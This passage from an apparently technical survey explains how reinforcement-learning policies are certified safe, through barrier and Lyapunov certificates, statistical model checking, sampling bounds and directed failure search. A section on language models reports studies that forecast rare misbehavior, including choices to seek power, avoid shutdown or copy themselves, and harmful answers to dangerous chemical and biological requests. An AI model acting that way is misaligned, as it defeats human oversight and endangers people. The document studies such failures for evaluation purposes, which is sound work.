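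If the stopped states count as unsafe instead, simulating an unsafe machine for long enough will reveal the failure. But no correct verifier can prove safety for every safe system.

Hosseini and colleagues reach the same conclusion for recurrent networks, which can also simulate any computer. They show that the question becomes decidable for piecewise-linear systems if the property covers only a fixed number of steps.

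In practice, the theorem means that a verifier needs a time limit and must be allowed to answer "unknown". It does not rule out a proof for any particular policy. A verifier can still guess an invariant and then check it, which involves only one step of the system, however long the system will run.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function describes an invariant by a formula. It assigns a number B(s) to every state and satisfies three conditions:

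> B(s) ≤ 0 for every permitted start state
> B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state
> if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(next state) ≤ 0

Every rollout starts with B at or below zero. The third condition keeps it there at each step, and the second ensures that no state with B(s) ≤ 0 is unsafe. These states therefore form a safe invariant, which can have a curved shape that a few polyhedra would describe badly.

In the one-variable system from the start of this section, the start states lie between −0.8 and 0.8, and the system fails at 2 or −2. The table shows tests of two candidates for B.

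| Condition | B(x) = x² − 0.81 | B(x) = x² − 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Start states | At most 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17, so it holds | At most 0.64 − 2.25 = −1.61, so it holds |
| Unsafe states | At least 4 − 0.81 = 3.19, so it holds | At least 4 − 2.25 = 1.75, so it holds |
| One step | x up to 0.9 leads to at most 0.8, where B = −0.17, so it holds | x = 1.4 has B = −0.29 but leads to 1.8, where B = 0.99, so it fails |

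Only the first candidate function proves that the policy is safe forever. The counterexample to the second is x = 1.4, which no rollout from the permitted start states reaches, so it shows a fault in the proposed function rather than in the policy.

A Lyapunov function proves a stronger property, that the system settles at a target state. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) gives the usual conditions for such a function V. It must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and strictly smaller after every step that starts away from the target. In the one-variable system, V(x) = x² meets these conditions for every x strictly between −1 and 1, so x settles at zero from any starting value in that range.

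A Lyapunov function V can also prove safety. If V falls at every step throughout the region where V(s) ≤ c, no rollout that starts in that region can leave it. If c is chosen so that the region contains every start state and no unsafe state, the region is a safe invariant.

Standard cart-pole cannot have a Lyapunov function with the upright resting position as its target, because the cart is always being pushed at full strength and so the cart and pole never come to rest. A barrier function suits the task better because it only has to show that the cart and pole stay within limits.

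### Learning a certificate and checking it

Finding a suitable function by hand is difficult for complex systems, so researchers train neural networks to propose one. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use a loop of training and checking:

1. Train a certificate network on sampled states, with a penalty for each state that breaks a condition.
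2. Once no sampled state breaks one, let a network verifier search the whole region for any state that does.
3. If the verifier finds such a state, add points near it to the training data and return to the first step. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid.

The second step turns the function into a proof. Methods that skip it and rely on large samples have the same gap as a test over sampled episodes. A related approach learns functions called supermartingales, which bound the probability of failure in random systems.

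Mandal and colleagues applied the loop to a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that gets stricter as the two get closer. They first trained networks of several sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated 4,000 runs with each. Five of the networks docked in every run, but they obeyed the speed limit in anywhere from 5% to 100% of runs. Larger networks did not consistently do better. One with two layers of 32 units obeyed the limit in 5% of runs, and one with two layers of 16 obeyed it in 30%.

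The certificate combines the two kinds of function. Its value must be below one threshold at the start and above a higher one in unsafe states, and it must fall by at least a small amount at every step until the spacecraft docks. The required fall was only 10⁻⁷ per step, so the function could take ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0. The proof guarantees that the spacecraft eventually docks, but gives no useful limit on how long docking takes.

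The standard form of the certificate succeeded in only one of 25 attempts of up to 12 hours each, and that was on the smallest start region. Fixing the function's values in advance in the goal and unsafe regions made training easier, and the loop then worked for starts up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. Mandal and colleagues then built a chain of policies and certificates, where each policy brings the spacecraft into the region covered by the previous certificate. A five-stage chain extended the proof to 11 metres and took a little over 5.7 hours to build.

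Researchers have recently tried to reduce the computation needed for the check or to build the check into training. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, calculate the training penalty over whole sets of states. A penalty of zero proves that all the conditions hold, so no separate check is needed. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the linear bounds developed for network verifiers.

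For systems in continuous time, the usual condition involves the derivative of B, which does not exist at the kinks if B is a ReLU network. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes a replacement condition that also applies at the kinks. Cart-pole in Gymnasium moves in discrete steps, so a barrier function for it needs no derivative.

The networks in this field are still small. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains policies with 177 parameters and certificates with 321 to 342, on an inverted pendulum and a path-following task. The cart-pole networks that Bacci and colleagues verified have about 4,600 parameters, but their method relies on a hand-designed template for each task.

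### Using the value function as a certificate

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already estimate the value of each state, but this value function often doesn't meet the conditions for a certificate.

Suppose the algorithm minimises a cost, with discount factor γ. The value J of a state is its immediate cost plus γ times the value of the next state. Rearranging this gives the condition for J to fall at every step:

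> J(next state) < J(s) only if cost(s) > (1 − γ) × J(s)

A state with a low immediate cost and a high future cost violates the condition, which happens more easily when γ is smaller. Long and colleagues illustrate this with the system new x = 2x + u, this time with no limit on u and a cost of x² + u². The optimal policy brings x to zero only if γ is above 1/3. With γ = 0.2, the optimal policy lets x grow by 38% at every step, because the discounted objective gives too little weight to the later cost.

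An existing method adds a correction term to the value function, but on this example it can prove stability only for γ above 0.809. Long and colleagues require only that a weighted average of V over several future steps be lower than V now. With two steps, this proves stability for γ above 0.623, and more steps bring the limit closer to the true value of 1/3. For policies trained on Gymnasium tasks, they learn the correction with a neural network. Because V may rise temporarily under this condition, the region where V is below a threshold is no longer guaranteed to be invariant.

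Value functions that measure survival are better suited to barriers. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, consider a reward of 1 for each safe step and 0 for an unsafe one, with the episode ending at the first failure. With γ = 0.99, a state from which the best policy survives forever has a value of 100. A state from which every policy fails within k steps has a value of at most

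> 100 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ)

For k = 10 this is 9.6. If every doomed state fails within a known number of steps, a threshold between the two values separates the safe states from the doomed ones, and the value function minus the threshold is a valid barrier. Tan and colleagues used a threshold of 50, which assumes that every doomed state fails within about 69 steps.

The theorem also requires the learned value to be accurate in every state. If doomed states fail within ten steps, the error can be as large as about 45. But training improves accuracy mainly in states that the policy visits, and a good policy rarely visits dangerous ones.

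In cart-pole experiments by Tan and colleagues, a standard network reached a mean return of 493 out of 500, but its value function satisfied the barrier conditions in only 48% of sampled states. Another version scored 500 and satisfied them in 75%. The policies may still be safe, since a failed certificate does not prove a policy unsafe, but the returns did not show how poor the certificates were. Training on examples of unsafe states and restricting the network's output to the possible range of values both improved the certificates. The team measured validity by sampling, so even 100% would have been statistical evidence and not a proof.

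A barrier of this kind, called a control barrier function, shows only that each state has some safe action. To certify a particular policy, one must also show that the policy chooses such an action. The maximal controlled invariant set contains every state from which some policy could stay safe forever. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives an inner approximation that lies within this set and an outer approximation that contains it. If a permitted start state lies outside the outer approximation, no amount of training can produce a policy that is safe from that state.

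### Certifying a policy without changing it

Many certificate methods, including the docking loop, retrain the policy along with the certificate. The proof then applies to the retrained policy, which may behave differently from the one that passed the original test. A regulator who receives a finished controller from a manufacturer cannot retrain it.

For this case, Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, treat the controller and one step of physics as a single function and use α,β-CROWN to check whether it maps a box of states into itself. Few systems have a box-shaped invariant, as the corner problem on cart-pole shows. They therefore train an invertible neural network, whose output determines its input exactly, to change the coordinates until a box in the new coordinates passes the check. In the original state space, this box is a curved invariant.

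The method found and proved invariants for all 45 of Song and colleagues' test systems. A rival method found none, but they had adapted it from one designed to retrain the controller, so the comparison is weak evidence of how hard the problems were. Each invariant guarantees safety only for rollouts that begin inside it, and only if it contains no unsafe state. A regulator would still have to check that it covers every permitted start state.

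## Probability guarantees from samples and their limits

A search for an invariant needs a model of the environment that a verifier can reason about. Statistical model checking needs only a simulator. The user first chooses two numbers. The tolerance ε is the largest acceptable probability that a run violates the property, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of approving a policy that exceeds this tolerance. The checker then simulates independent runs, each with a new random start state and new random disturbances. If a run violates the property, the checker returns it as a counterexample. If N runs in a row satisfy the property, the checker concludes with confidence 1 − δ that a new run violates it with probability at most ε. The zero-failure bound gives N:

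> (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, so N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

With ε and δ both at 1%, the checker needs 459 runs without a violation. Raising the confidence by lowering δ to one in a million only about triples that number, to 1,375, whereas lowering ε to 0.01% with δ still at 1% multiplies it by about 100, to 46,050.

The checker can also reject a policy whose violation probability is below ε. With ε at 1%, it has about a 37% chance of rejecting a policy that fails in one run in 1,000.

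### Comparison with a benchmark pass and a proof

The table compares the 459-run check on CartPole-v1, where any fall within 500 steps is a violation, to the benchmark's pass mark of 475 over 100 episodes and to bounded safety over 500 steps.

| Policy | Chance of passing the benchmark | Chance of passing the 459-run check | Satisfies bounded safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at step 10 in 4% of episodes | 79% | Below 1 in 100 million | No |
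| Falls at step 480 in every episode | 100% | 0% | No |
| Falls in 1.2 of every ten million episodes | Almost 100% | 99.99% | No |
| Never falls within 500 steps | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The check is much stricter than the benchmark because long episodes cannot make up for a fall, but it is not a proof of safety. The policy that falls in 1.2 of every ten million episodes has the failure rate that König and colleagues measured for their tree d10. A certificate for it at ε = 1% would be correct, yet the policy would still violate bounded safety. A small enough ε would exclude this policy, but any ε above zero allows rarer failures.

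### Searching for a policy that passes

Curcio and colleagues, who audited published walking policies with this kind of check, also built it into a training method called SMC-ES. "ES" stands for evolution strategy, a way of improving a policy without computing gradients. The method treats the network's parameters as a list of numbers. It makes two versions of the list, one with a random vector added and one with the same vector subtracted, and simulates both to see which does better. Averaging the results over many random vectors gives the direction in which to move the parameters.

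A scenario is a start state together with a sequence of disturbances. SMC-ES alternates between searching and checking:

1. Choose a small, varied set of scenarios.
2. Search for a policy that breaks no safety constraint in any of them and has the highest possible worst-case return.
3. Check the policy on new random scenarios, with ε and δ both at 1%. A scenario is a counterexample if the policy breaks a constraint or its return falls below the worst case found in the search, minus a small tolerance.
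4. If the check finds no counterexample, return the policy together with its certified return. Otherwise, add the counterexamples to the set and search again.

During training, Curcio and colleagues removed the walking tasks' bonus for staying upright and made staying upright a strict constraint, so that a policy could not trade an occasional fall for speed. They added the bonus back when reporting returns.

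The loop stops the first time a policy passes, so the chance of approving a bad policy could grow with each check. If each check wrongly approved a bad policy 1% of the time, ten checks of bad policies would have a 9.6% chance of approving at least one. Curcio and colleagues' correctness argument covers only a single check, but they say approval required well over 1,000 clean runs. A policy that fails in more than 1% of runs would pass 1,000 in a row less than once in 23,000 attempts, so the total chance of a wrong approval would stay below 1% even after 200 checks.

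#### Results on walking robots

The table shows the returns that SMC-ES certified, with and without noise, and the highest average return that Curcio and colleagues quote for a rival algorithm without noise. The times are for training without noise.

| Robot | Certified return | Certified return with noise | Best rival average | Time on up to 1,000 processors | Estimated time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
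| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | 11,888 | 17 hours | 10,911 hours |
| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | 10,133 | 9 hours | 5,754 hours |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 4,722 | 7,397 | 8 hours | 3,205 hours |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | 4,104 | 7 hours | 2,891 hours |

The comparison favours the rivals, because a certified return is a level that nearly every episode must reach, while the rival figures are averages from near the end of training. The Humanoid result is therefore impressive, but on Ant the certified return is more than a third below the best average.

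Curcio and colleagues write that their Humanoid policy guarantees that the agent "never falls regardless of its initial state", but their certificate does not support this. It shows, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of episodes end in a fall or a return below 12,240. Using all the evidence, 1,000 runs without a failure, only lowers that bound to 0.46% at the same confidence. "Never" and "regardless" describe bounded safety, which would need a proof. Their formal definition of the guarantee is correct, and only the summary overstates it.

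In the noisy version of the tasks, every sensor reading and motor command had a random error with a standard deviation of 1%. Curcio and colleagues trained new policies under this noise, and certified returns on the four robots fell by 10% to 27%. The search took more iterations but fewer checks, which they attribute to the noise having already made the policies robust. These certificates cover only this kind of noise. A sensor that sticks at one value, for example, would need its own simulation.

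The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The Humanoid policy would take an estimated 15 months on one processor, whereas the standard algorithms in the comparison trained in five to 20 hours on one graphics processor. Adding processors has diminishing returns because the machines spend more of their time exchanging network parameters. On a simpler task, going from 128 to 1,024 processor cores cut the time from 4.05 hours to 1.02, so eight times as many cores gave only about four times the speed.

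### Guarantees for policies that sometimes fail

A tester can also keep going after a failure and calculate a bound from the number of failures. The 515 failures in 50,000 cart-pole runs described in *Formal Policy Synthesis for Continuous-Space Systems via Reinforcement Learning* are an early example. The observed success rate was 98.97%. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average over independent runs can exceed the true value by a given margin, here the 1.47 percentage points between 98.97% and 97.5%:

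> exp(−2 × 50,000 × 0.0147²) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁰

The study therefore places the true success probability between 0.975 and 1, with a 4 in ten billion chance of error. A policy that failed 515 times cannot have a success probability of 1, so the upper limit is uninformative. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a loose bound when failures are rare. At 95% confidence it puts the failure rate below 1.58%, while the Clopper–Pearson method puts it below 1.11%. With ε and δ at 1%, a statistical model checker would almost certainly have rejected this policy, because at the observed failure rate the chance of completing the required 459 runs without a failure is below 1%.

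Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, call a policy "probably approximately safe" if its failure probability is below a limit with a stated confidence. They simulate N runs, set aside the k runs that violate the safety condition, and fit a simple barrier function to the rest. The limit on the failure probability is

> ε = (k + L + √(L² + 2kL)) / N, where L = ln(1/δ)

The method was tested on a cart-pole task in which the cart should stay within one unit of the centre. With 10,000 runs and a confidence of 99.999%, a policy trained for a million steps was safe with probability at least 0.984. By the formula, this bound corresponds to about 100 violating runs. For a policy trained for 300,000 steps, the lower bound was only 0.141.

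These figures depend on a generous definition of a safe run. Each step outside the permitted range costs 5, and a run is safe if its total discounted cost is at most 20. A cart can therefore spend four steps outside the range and still count as safe. Later violations add less to the total because of discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cart that left the range at step 310 and stayed out until step 500 would have a total cost of about 19 and still count as safe.

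The barrier function adds little to the guarantee. ε depends only on the number of runs, the number of violations and the confidence, so it is the same whatever barrier the method finds. The barrier regions also overlapped the unsafe zone, even for the better policy, which could not happen with a barrier that had passed the checks described in the previous section.

### Why no fixed number of samples is always enough

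All these methods accept some failures. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that no number of samples fixed in advance by the size of the problem is enough to show that a policy succeeds with probability one.

The systems have finitely many states. At each step, the policy's action moves the system to a random next state, and the tester can sample these moves but does not know their probabilities. The property to check is that the policy reaches a target with probability one, with no time limit.

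The usual certificate for this property is a ranking supermartingale. It gives every state s a rank V(s) of at least zero, and at every state outside the target the rank must fall on average by at least some fixed amount c:

> V(s) ≥ (average of V over the next states) + c, with c > 0

Since ranks cannot become negative, a rollout from s takes at most V(s)/c steps on average to reach the target, and therefore reaches it with probability one. Unlike a Lyapunov function, the rank may rise on individual steps.

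#### A three-state example

Suppose the states are Start, Wait and Goal. Start always leads to Wait. From Wait, the system moves to Goal with probability r and otherwise stays in Wait. Give Goal rank 0, Wait rank 1 and Start rank 2. From Wait, the average next rank is 1 − r, so the rank falls by r on average. These ranks are a valid certificate for every r above zero, however small. If r is zero, the system never reaches Goal and no valid certificate exists.

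The tester therefore has to find out whether r is zero, and only an observed move from Wait to Goal can show that it isn't. Although the number of states is always three, the tester needs 459 samples from Wait for a 99% chance of seeing such a move if r is 0.01, 4.6 million if r is one in a million, and 4.6 billion if r is one in a billion.

No fixed number of samples is enough to judge this certificate correctly 99% of the time for every value of r. Suppose a verifier could do so with a million samples. If r is zero, every sample from Wait stays in Wait, and the verifier must reject the certificate at least 99% of the time. If r is one in a billion, the certificate is valid, but a million samples have only a 0.1% chance of containing a move to Goal. Otherwise the verifier receives the same data as when r is zero, so it still rejects the certificate at least 98.9% of the time. The same argument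 applies to any other fixed number of samples, because r can always be smaller.

Akshay and colleagues also use the three-state example to argue that a fixed number of samples is not enough to learn a certificate, because the learner must first observe the move to Goal. But a learner could guess the ranks 2, 1 and 0 without seeing that move, and they would be correct for every r above zero. Adding a fourth state fixes the argument. Suppose Start leads to A or B with equal probability, and the system almost always stays in whichever state it enters. In one version, the rare moves are from A to B and from B to Goal; in the other, they are from B to A and from A to Goal. A valid certificate must rank A higher than B in the first version and B higher than A in the second. Until a rare move occurs, the samples look the same in both versions, so a learner who guesses will be wrong at least half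 the time in one of them.

This result does not contradict statistical model checking, which makes a weaker claim about runs of limited length. If a walking robot has a one-in-a-million chance of falling at each step, it falls in about 0.05% of 500-step episodes and has a 79% chance of passing a 459-run check. The resulting certificate is true, but if the robot keeps walking without a time limit, it will eventually fall with probability one.

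### What a known minimum probability adds

The obstacle disappears if the tester knows a number p_min such that every possible move has a probability of at least p_min. In the three-state example with p_min = 0.01, if 459 samples from Wait include no move to Goal, the tester can conclude with 99% confidence that the move is impossible.

In larger systems, the number of samples needed depends on how far away the target is. If the policy can reach the target from every state in at most D steps, then it does so within D steps with probability at least p_min^D. With p_min = 0.1 and D = 2, a tester needs 459 episodes for a 99% chance of seeing the policy reach the target. With D = 5 the number is about 460,000, and with D = 10 it is about 46 billion.

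Seeing one route to the target does not yet provide a certificate, because the rank must fall on average at every state. Akshay and colleagues estimate all the transition probabilities from samples and compute the expected number of steps to the target in the estimated model. They use these numbers as ranks. In that model, the average next rank is exactly 1 lower at every state outside the target. An error in the estimated probabilities changes the average next rank by at most Bη, where B is the highest rank and η is the total error. The ranks are therefore also valid for the real system if

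> B × η < 1

In the three-state example with r = 0.01, the expected number of steps is 100 from Wait and 101 from Start. The total error must then be below 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the tester has to estimate r to within about half a percentage point.

The resulting guarantee is stronger than one from statistical model checking. With confidence 1 − δ, the policy reaches the target with probability one. Knowing p_min removes the need for ε, but δ remains because the sample could still be misleading.

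The guarantee requires many samples. For p_min = 0.1 and D = 5, the method has to estimate the transition probabilities with a total error of about 3 in 100 million. The tester usually does not know D and has to assume its largest possible value, one less than the number of states. Akshay and colleagues do not know whether this requirement is unavoidable. In their tests on seven small systems, the condition Bη < 1 failed on three, but the certificate was valid on all seven. They created each "real" system by slightly changing the estimated one, so the tests show that the condition is stricter than necessary but not how many samples the method needs in practice.

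Akshay and colleagues call it a mild assumption that p_min is known. That may be true for a system with a few well-understood random events, but sampling cannot determine p_min, because a sample never rules out a rarer move. Standard cart-pole has no useful p_min, because its start states are drawn from a continuous range in which each point has probability zero.

### Is a probability enough for deployment?

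König and colleagues argue that "any form of probabilistic safety guarantee is insufficient" for deploying reinforcement learning where safety is critical. They say a policy deployed in a high-risk environment needs a formal proof. Their tree d10 is good evidence for part of this view, because it fails so rarely that an ordinary test would almost certainly miss the failures.

Curcio and colleagues conclude the opposite, calling their method "a viable approach for the safe deployment of automatically generated controllers". They argue that proof methods either need known dynamics and hand-made certificates or become unmanageable on complex systems, and that the general problem is undecidable. They consider rigorous testing essential when a proof is unavailable.

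The two groups disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. König and colleagues proved trees safe on tasks with two or four state variables, and even there they could not prove any cart-pole tree safe for 200 steps. The closed-loop verifiers in the 2026 competition handled at most 12 state variables, far fewer than a simulated humanoid has. If a proof is required, nobody can currently deploy a learned walking policy for such a robot in a safety-critical role, a consequence that König and colleagues might accept.

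Their claim is too strong as a general rule, because a proof also leaves some risk. The proof applies to a model of the environment, and they acknowledge that the dynamics have to be known. If engineers think there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model omits something dangerous, a proof cannot remove the risk from that omission. A statistical certificate at one in a million would then be almost as reassuring as the proof. Both kinds of guarantee have this weakness when they depend on simulated physics, and Curcio and colleagues leave tests on physical robots for later work.

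The 1% failure bound that Curcio and colleagues chose is too weak for most uses where a fall could injure someone. A thousand robots that each run one episode a day could have ten falls a day without contradicting the certificate. The acceptable ε depends on how many runs the deployment will have and how much harm a failure does. A buyer can calculate it before testing, and if the required number of runs is feasible, a statistical guarantee may be adequate. But a malicious user who can choose the start state will pick one that fails, however rare it is, so only a guarantee for every start state helps in that case.

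### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is a policy that chooses the next piece of text. When it can also run programs or use websites, developers call it an agent. These models have billions of parameters and accept almost any text as input, so a proof that covers every input is not feasible. The arithmetic of statistical model checking still applies. If an agent completes 459 randomly drawn tasks without a violation, its violation rate on that distribution of tasks is at most 1% with 99% confidence. This bound is of little use for a service that handles billions of requests a day, because a 1% rate could mean tens of millions of violations daily.

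In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model usually picks its words at random from a distribution, so the same request can produce a harmless answer many times and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues measure each request's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behavior. A request with a probability of one in 10,000 is more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion, even if neither has yet produced a bad answer.

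They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. For a large enough number of requests n, extreme value theory suggests a straight line:

> −ln(−ln p) = (ln n + b) / a

Here p is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, and a and b are constants fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the test. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0001%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01%. The line then predicts that one in 10,000 has a probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 above 1.7%.

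Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

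A second set of experiments is closer to how agents behave. The model received one of 100,000 instructions about its role, then chose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in the cases where a forecast was needed because no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above one half. Jones and colleagues note that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in more open situations.

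These forecasts are not certificates, because they have no stated confidence and assume that the line continues beyond the data. Some such assumption is unavoidable, as Akshay and colleagues' result shows, because samples alone cannot rule out a rare event that has not yet occurred. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how this assumption can fail. If one request in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million requests will probably contain none, while ten billion requests in deployment will contain about 100. The forecast will then be too low. The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its worst scores on large samples are easier to predict from small ones, but training on data without the dangerous kind of request cannot teach the model about it.

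#### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports how five models responded to 313 harmful requests they had been trained to refuse. When limited to its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. As with cart-pole policies, testing the greedy version reveals little about a deployed version that chooses its actions by random sampling.

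Taking 10,000 samples per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this altered version, and correct for the change. Each harmful answer x counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

> estimate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the answer's probabilities under the original and altered models. For example, suppose 100 of 500 answers sampled from the altered model are harmful, and each harmful answer was 2,000 times as likely under that model as under the original. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 100/(500 × 2,000), or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original model and finding none harmful would only show, at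 95% confidence, that this probability is below 0.6%.

The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works well only if the altered model produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the altered model almost never produces one of those kinds, the estimate will usually be too low. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one request is therefore a poor guide to the risk in deployment. They too use extreme value theory to extend their estimates to unseen requests.

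*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also measures failures where they are common to estimate how often they occur where they are rare. It reverses the effect of fine-tuning to make a model fail more often, then extrapolates along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The estimate again depends on the trend staying straight outside the measured range.

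#### A test against real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts with an actual deployment, which Jones and colleagues never did. It covers 20 kinds of misbehavior by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The forecasts are based on how test results related to later rates of misbehavior in earlier models of the same series. They were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in real use, much closer than most estimates of rare failures.

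That accuracy applies to misbehavior the testers had already defined. For new kinds of misaligned behavior, the study set a detection threshold of about 0.003% in advance. At that rate, a service that gives a billion answers a day would give about 30,000 misaligned ones.

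## Finding failures on purpose and retraining on them

When a test draws start states at random, the policy handles most of them easily. For the cart-pole tree d10, a random test needs around 25 million episodes to have a good chance of producing a failure. A directed search picks start states or disturbances that are more likely to cause a failure, so it can find rare failures much sooner. A programmer can then retrain the policy on those failures.

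### Directed search

The simplest kind of directed search is optimisation. The tester scores each episode by how close it came to failure, using, for example, the pole's largest lean on cart-pole. The tester then changes the start state slightly, keeps the change if the lean grows, and repeats. This works best when nearby starts have similar scores. They may not if the policy switches between two fixed pushes, because a tiny change in the start can turn a left push into a right one and alter the rest of the episode.

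A search can also look for disturbances that make a policy fail. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two such methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent to choose disturbances that lead to failure, and diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model to produce them. Both methods found rare failures where random testing had found none. The study then looked for disturbance patterns shared by many failures and for the time steps that most influenced the outcome, so that engineers could fix a common cause.

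#### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

When a test records only whether an episode failed, an optimiser has no signal to guide its search until it finds a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the start state. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained the network on the training log, which includes earlier versions of the agent that failed much more often. For example, after about 300,000 episodes of training, their simulated humanoid, which has to stay standing, fell once in 110,000 episodes.

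The search draws many start states from the ordinary distribution, runs the agent only from the one the predictor rates riskiest, and repeats this until the agent fails. For each task, the table gives the median number of episodes needed across five agents.

| Task | Random starts | Starts that caused failures in training | Starts chosen by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
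| Simulated driving | 1,000 | – | 5 |

On the humanoid, using the predictor cut the expected time to find a failure from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A random test of 300,000 episodes, as many as in all of training, would still have a 7% chance of finding no failure.

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often an agent fails. They used importance sampling, the technique described earlier for language models, which samples risky cases more often and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of start x and f(x) is its predicted failure probability, the most efficient choice is to sample in proportion to

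> p(x) × √f(x)

Each failure is then weighted by how often its start occurs in ordinary use, divided by how often it occurs in the test. Suppose 1% of starts are hard and fail 1% of the time, while the rest fail once in a million episodes. The formula raises the share of hard starts in the test from 1% to about 50%. The tester then sees a failure about once in 200 episodes instead of once in 10,000, and counts each one as about a fiftieth of a failure.

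With the predictor's guidance, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed 510,000. The predictor also helped to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Ordinary testing had found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36, but the predictor-guided estimates led to a version that was more than three times as reliable.

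#### Newer search methods

Recent methods also learn from training logs. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) builds on Indago, a tool that trains a failure predictor on such a log and searches for the environment settings with the highest predicted risk. *The Pursuit of Diversity* also favors settings that differ from each other, so that the search covers more of the conditions the agent may face. *DreamTest* (2026) uses the log to train a world model, a learned simulator that predicts an episode step by step. The search tries candidates in the world model first and runs only the most promising ones in the real simulator.

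These methods work only if the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier versions. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) also points out that Indago needs test cases labelled as passes or failures. A tester who receives only the finished policy does not have the training log.

Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, repeatedly changes a set of starting inputs in search of a crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing on a mountain-car task, a two-legged walking robot and a driving simulator. MDPFuzz found crashes most effectively, while SeqDivFuzz found more varied ones. Random testing did better than many of the fuzzers, particularly on simple tasks.

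That result does not carry over to very rare failures. The three agents failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random episodes, so random testing would find a failure within about 90 episodes on average. Even the most reliable of the three, the mountain-car agent, failed about 90,000 times as often as d10.

A search can also find start states from which no policy could succeed. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded from the same start. This rule excludes impossible starts, but also any real failure that the two policies share.

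### When a search finds nothing

The zero-failure bound holds only when episodes are drawn at random from the distribution of interest, so it does not apply to a directed search. If a search runs 10,000 episodes without a failure, the policy may be safe, or the search may have missed the episodes in which the policy fails. For one of the five humanoid agents, replaying every start that had caused a failure in training produced no failures. The agent had learned to handle those starts but still fell from others.

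Importance sampling corrects for how the search chooses starts, but it works badly if the search almost never visits some of the failures. Suppose a policy always fails from one start in 10,000, and the predictor wrongly rates those starts as safe, so the search picks one only once in ten million episodes. A search of 10,000 episodes then misses them 99.9% of the time and gives an estimated failure rate of zero. If it does pick one, that failure is weighted as 1,000 failures, and the estimate jumps to 10%. The estimate averages to the true rate of 0.01% over many searches, but is almost always far off in any single search.

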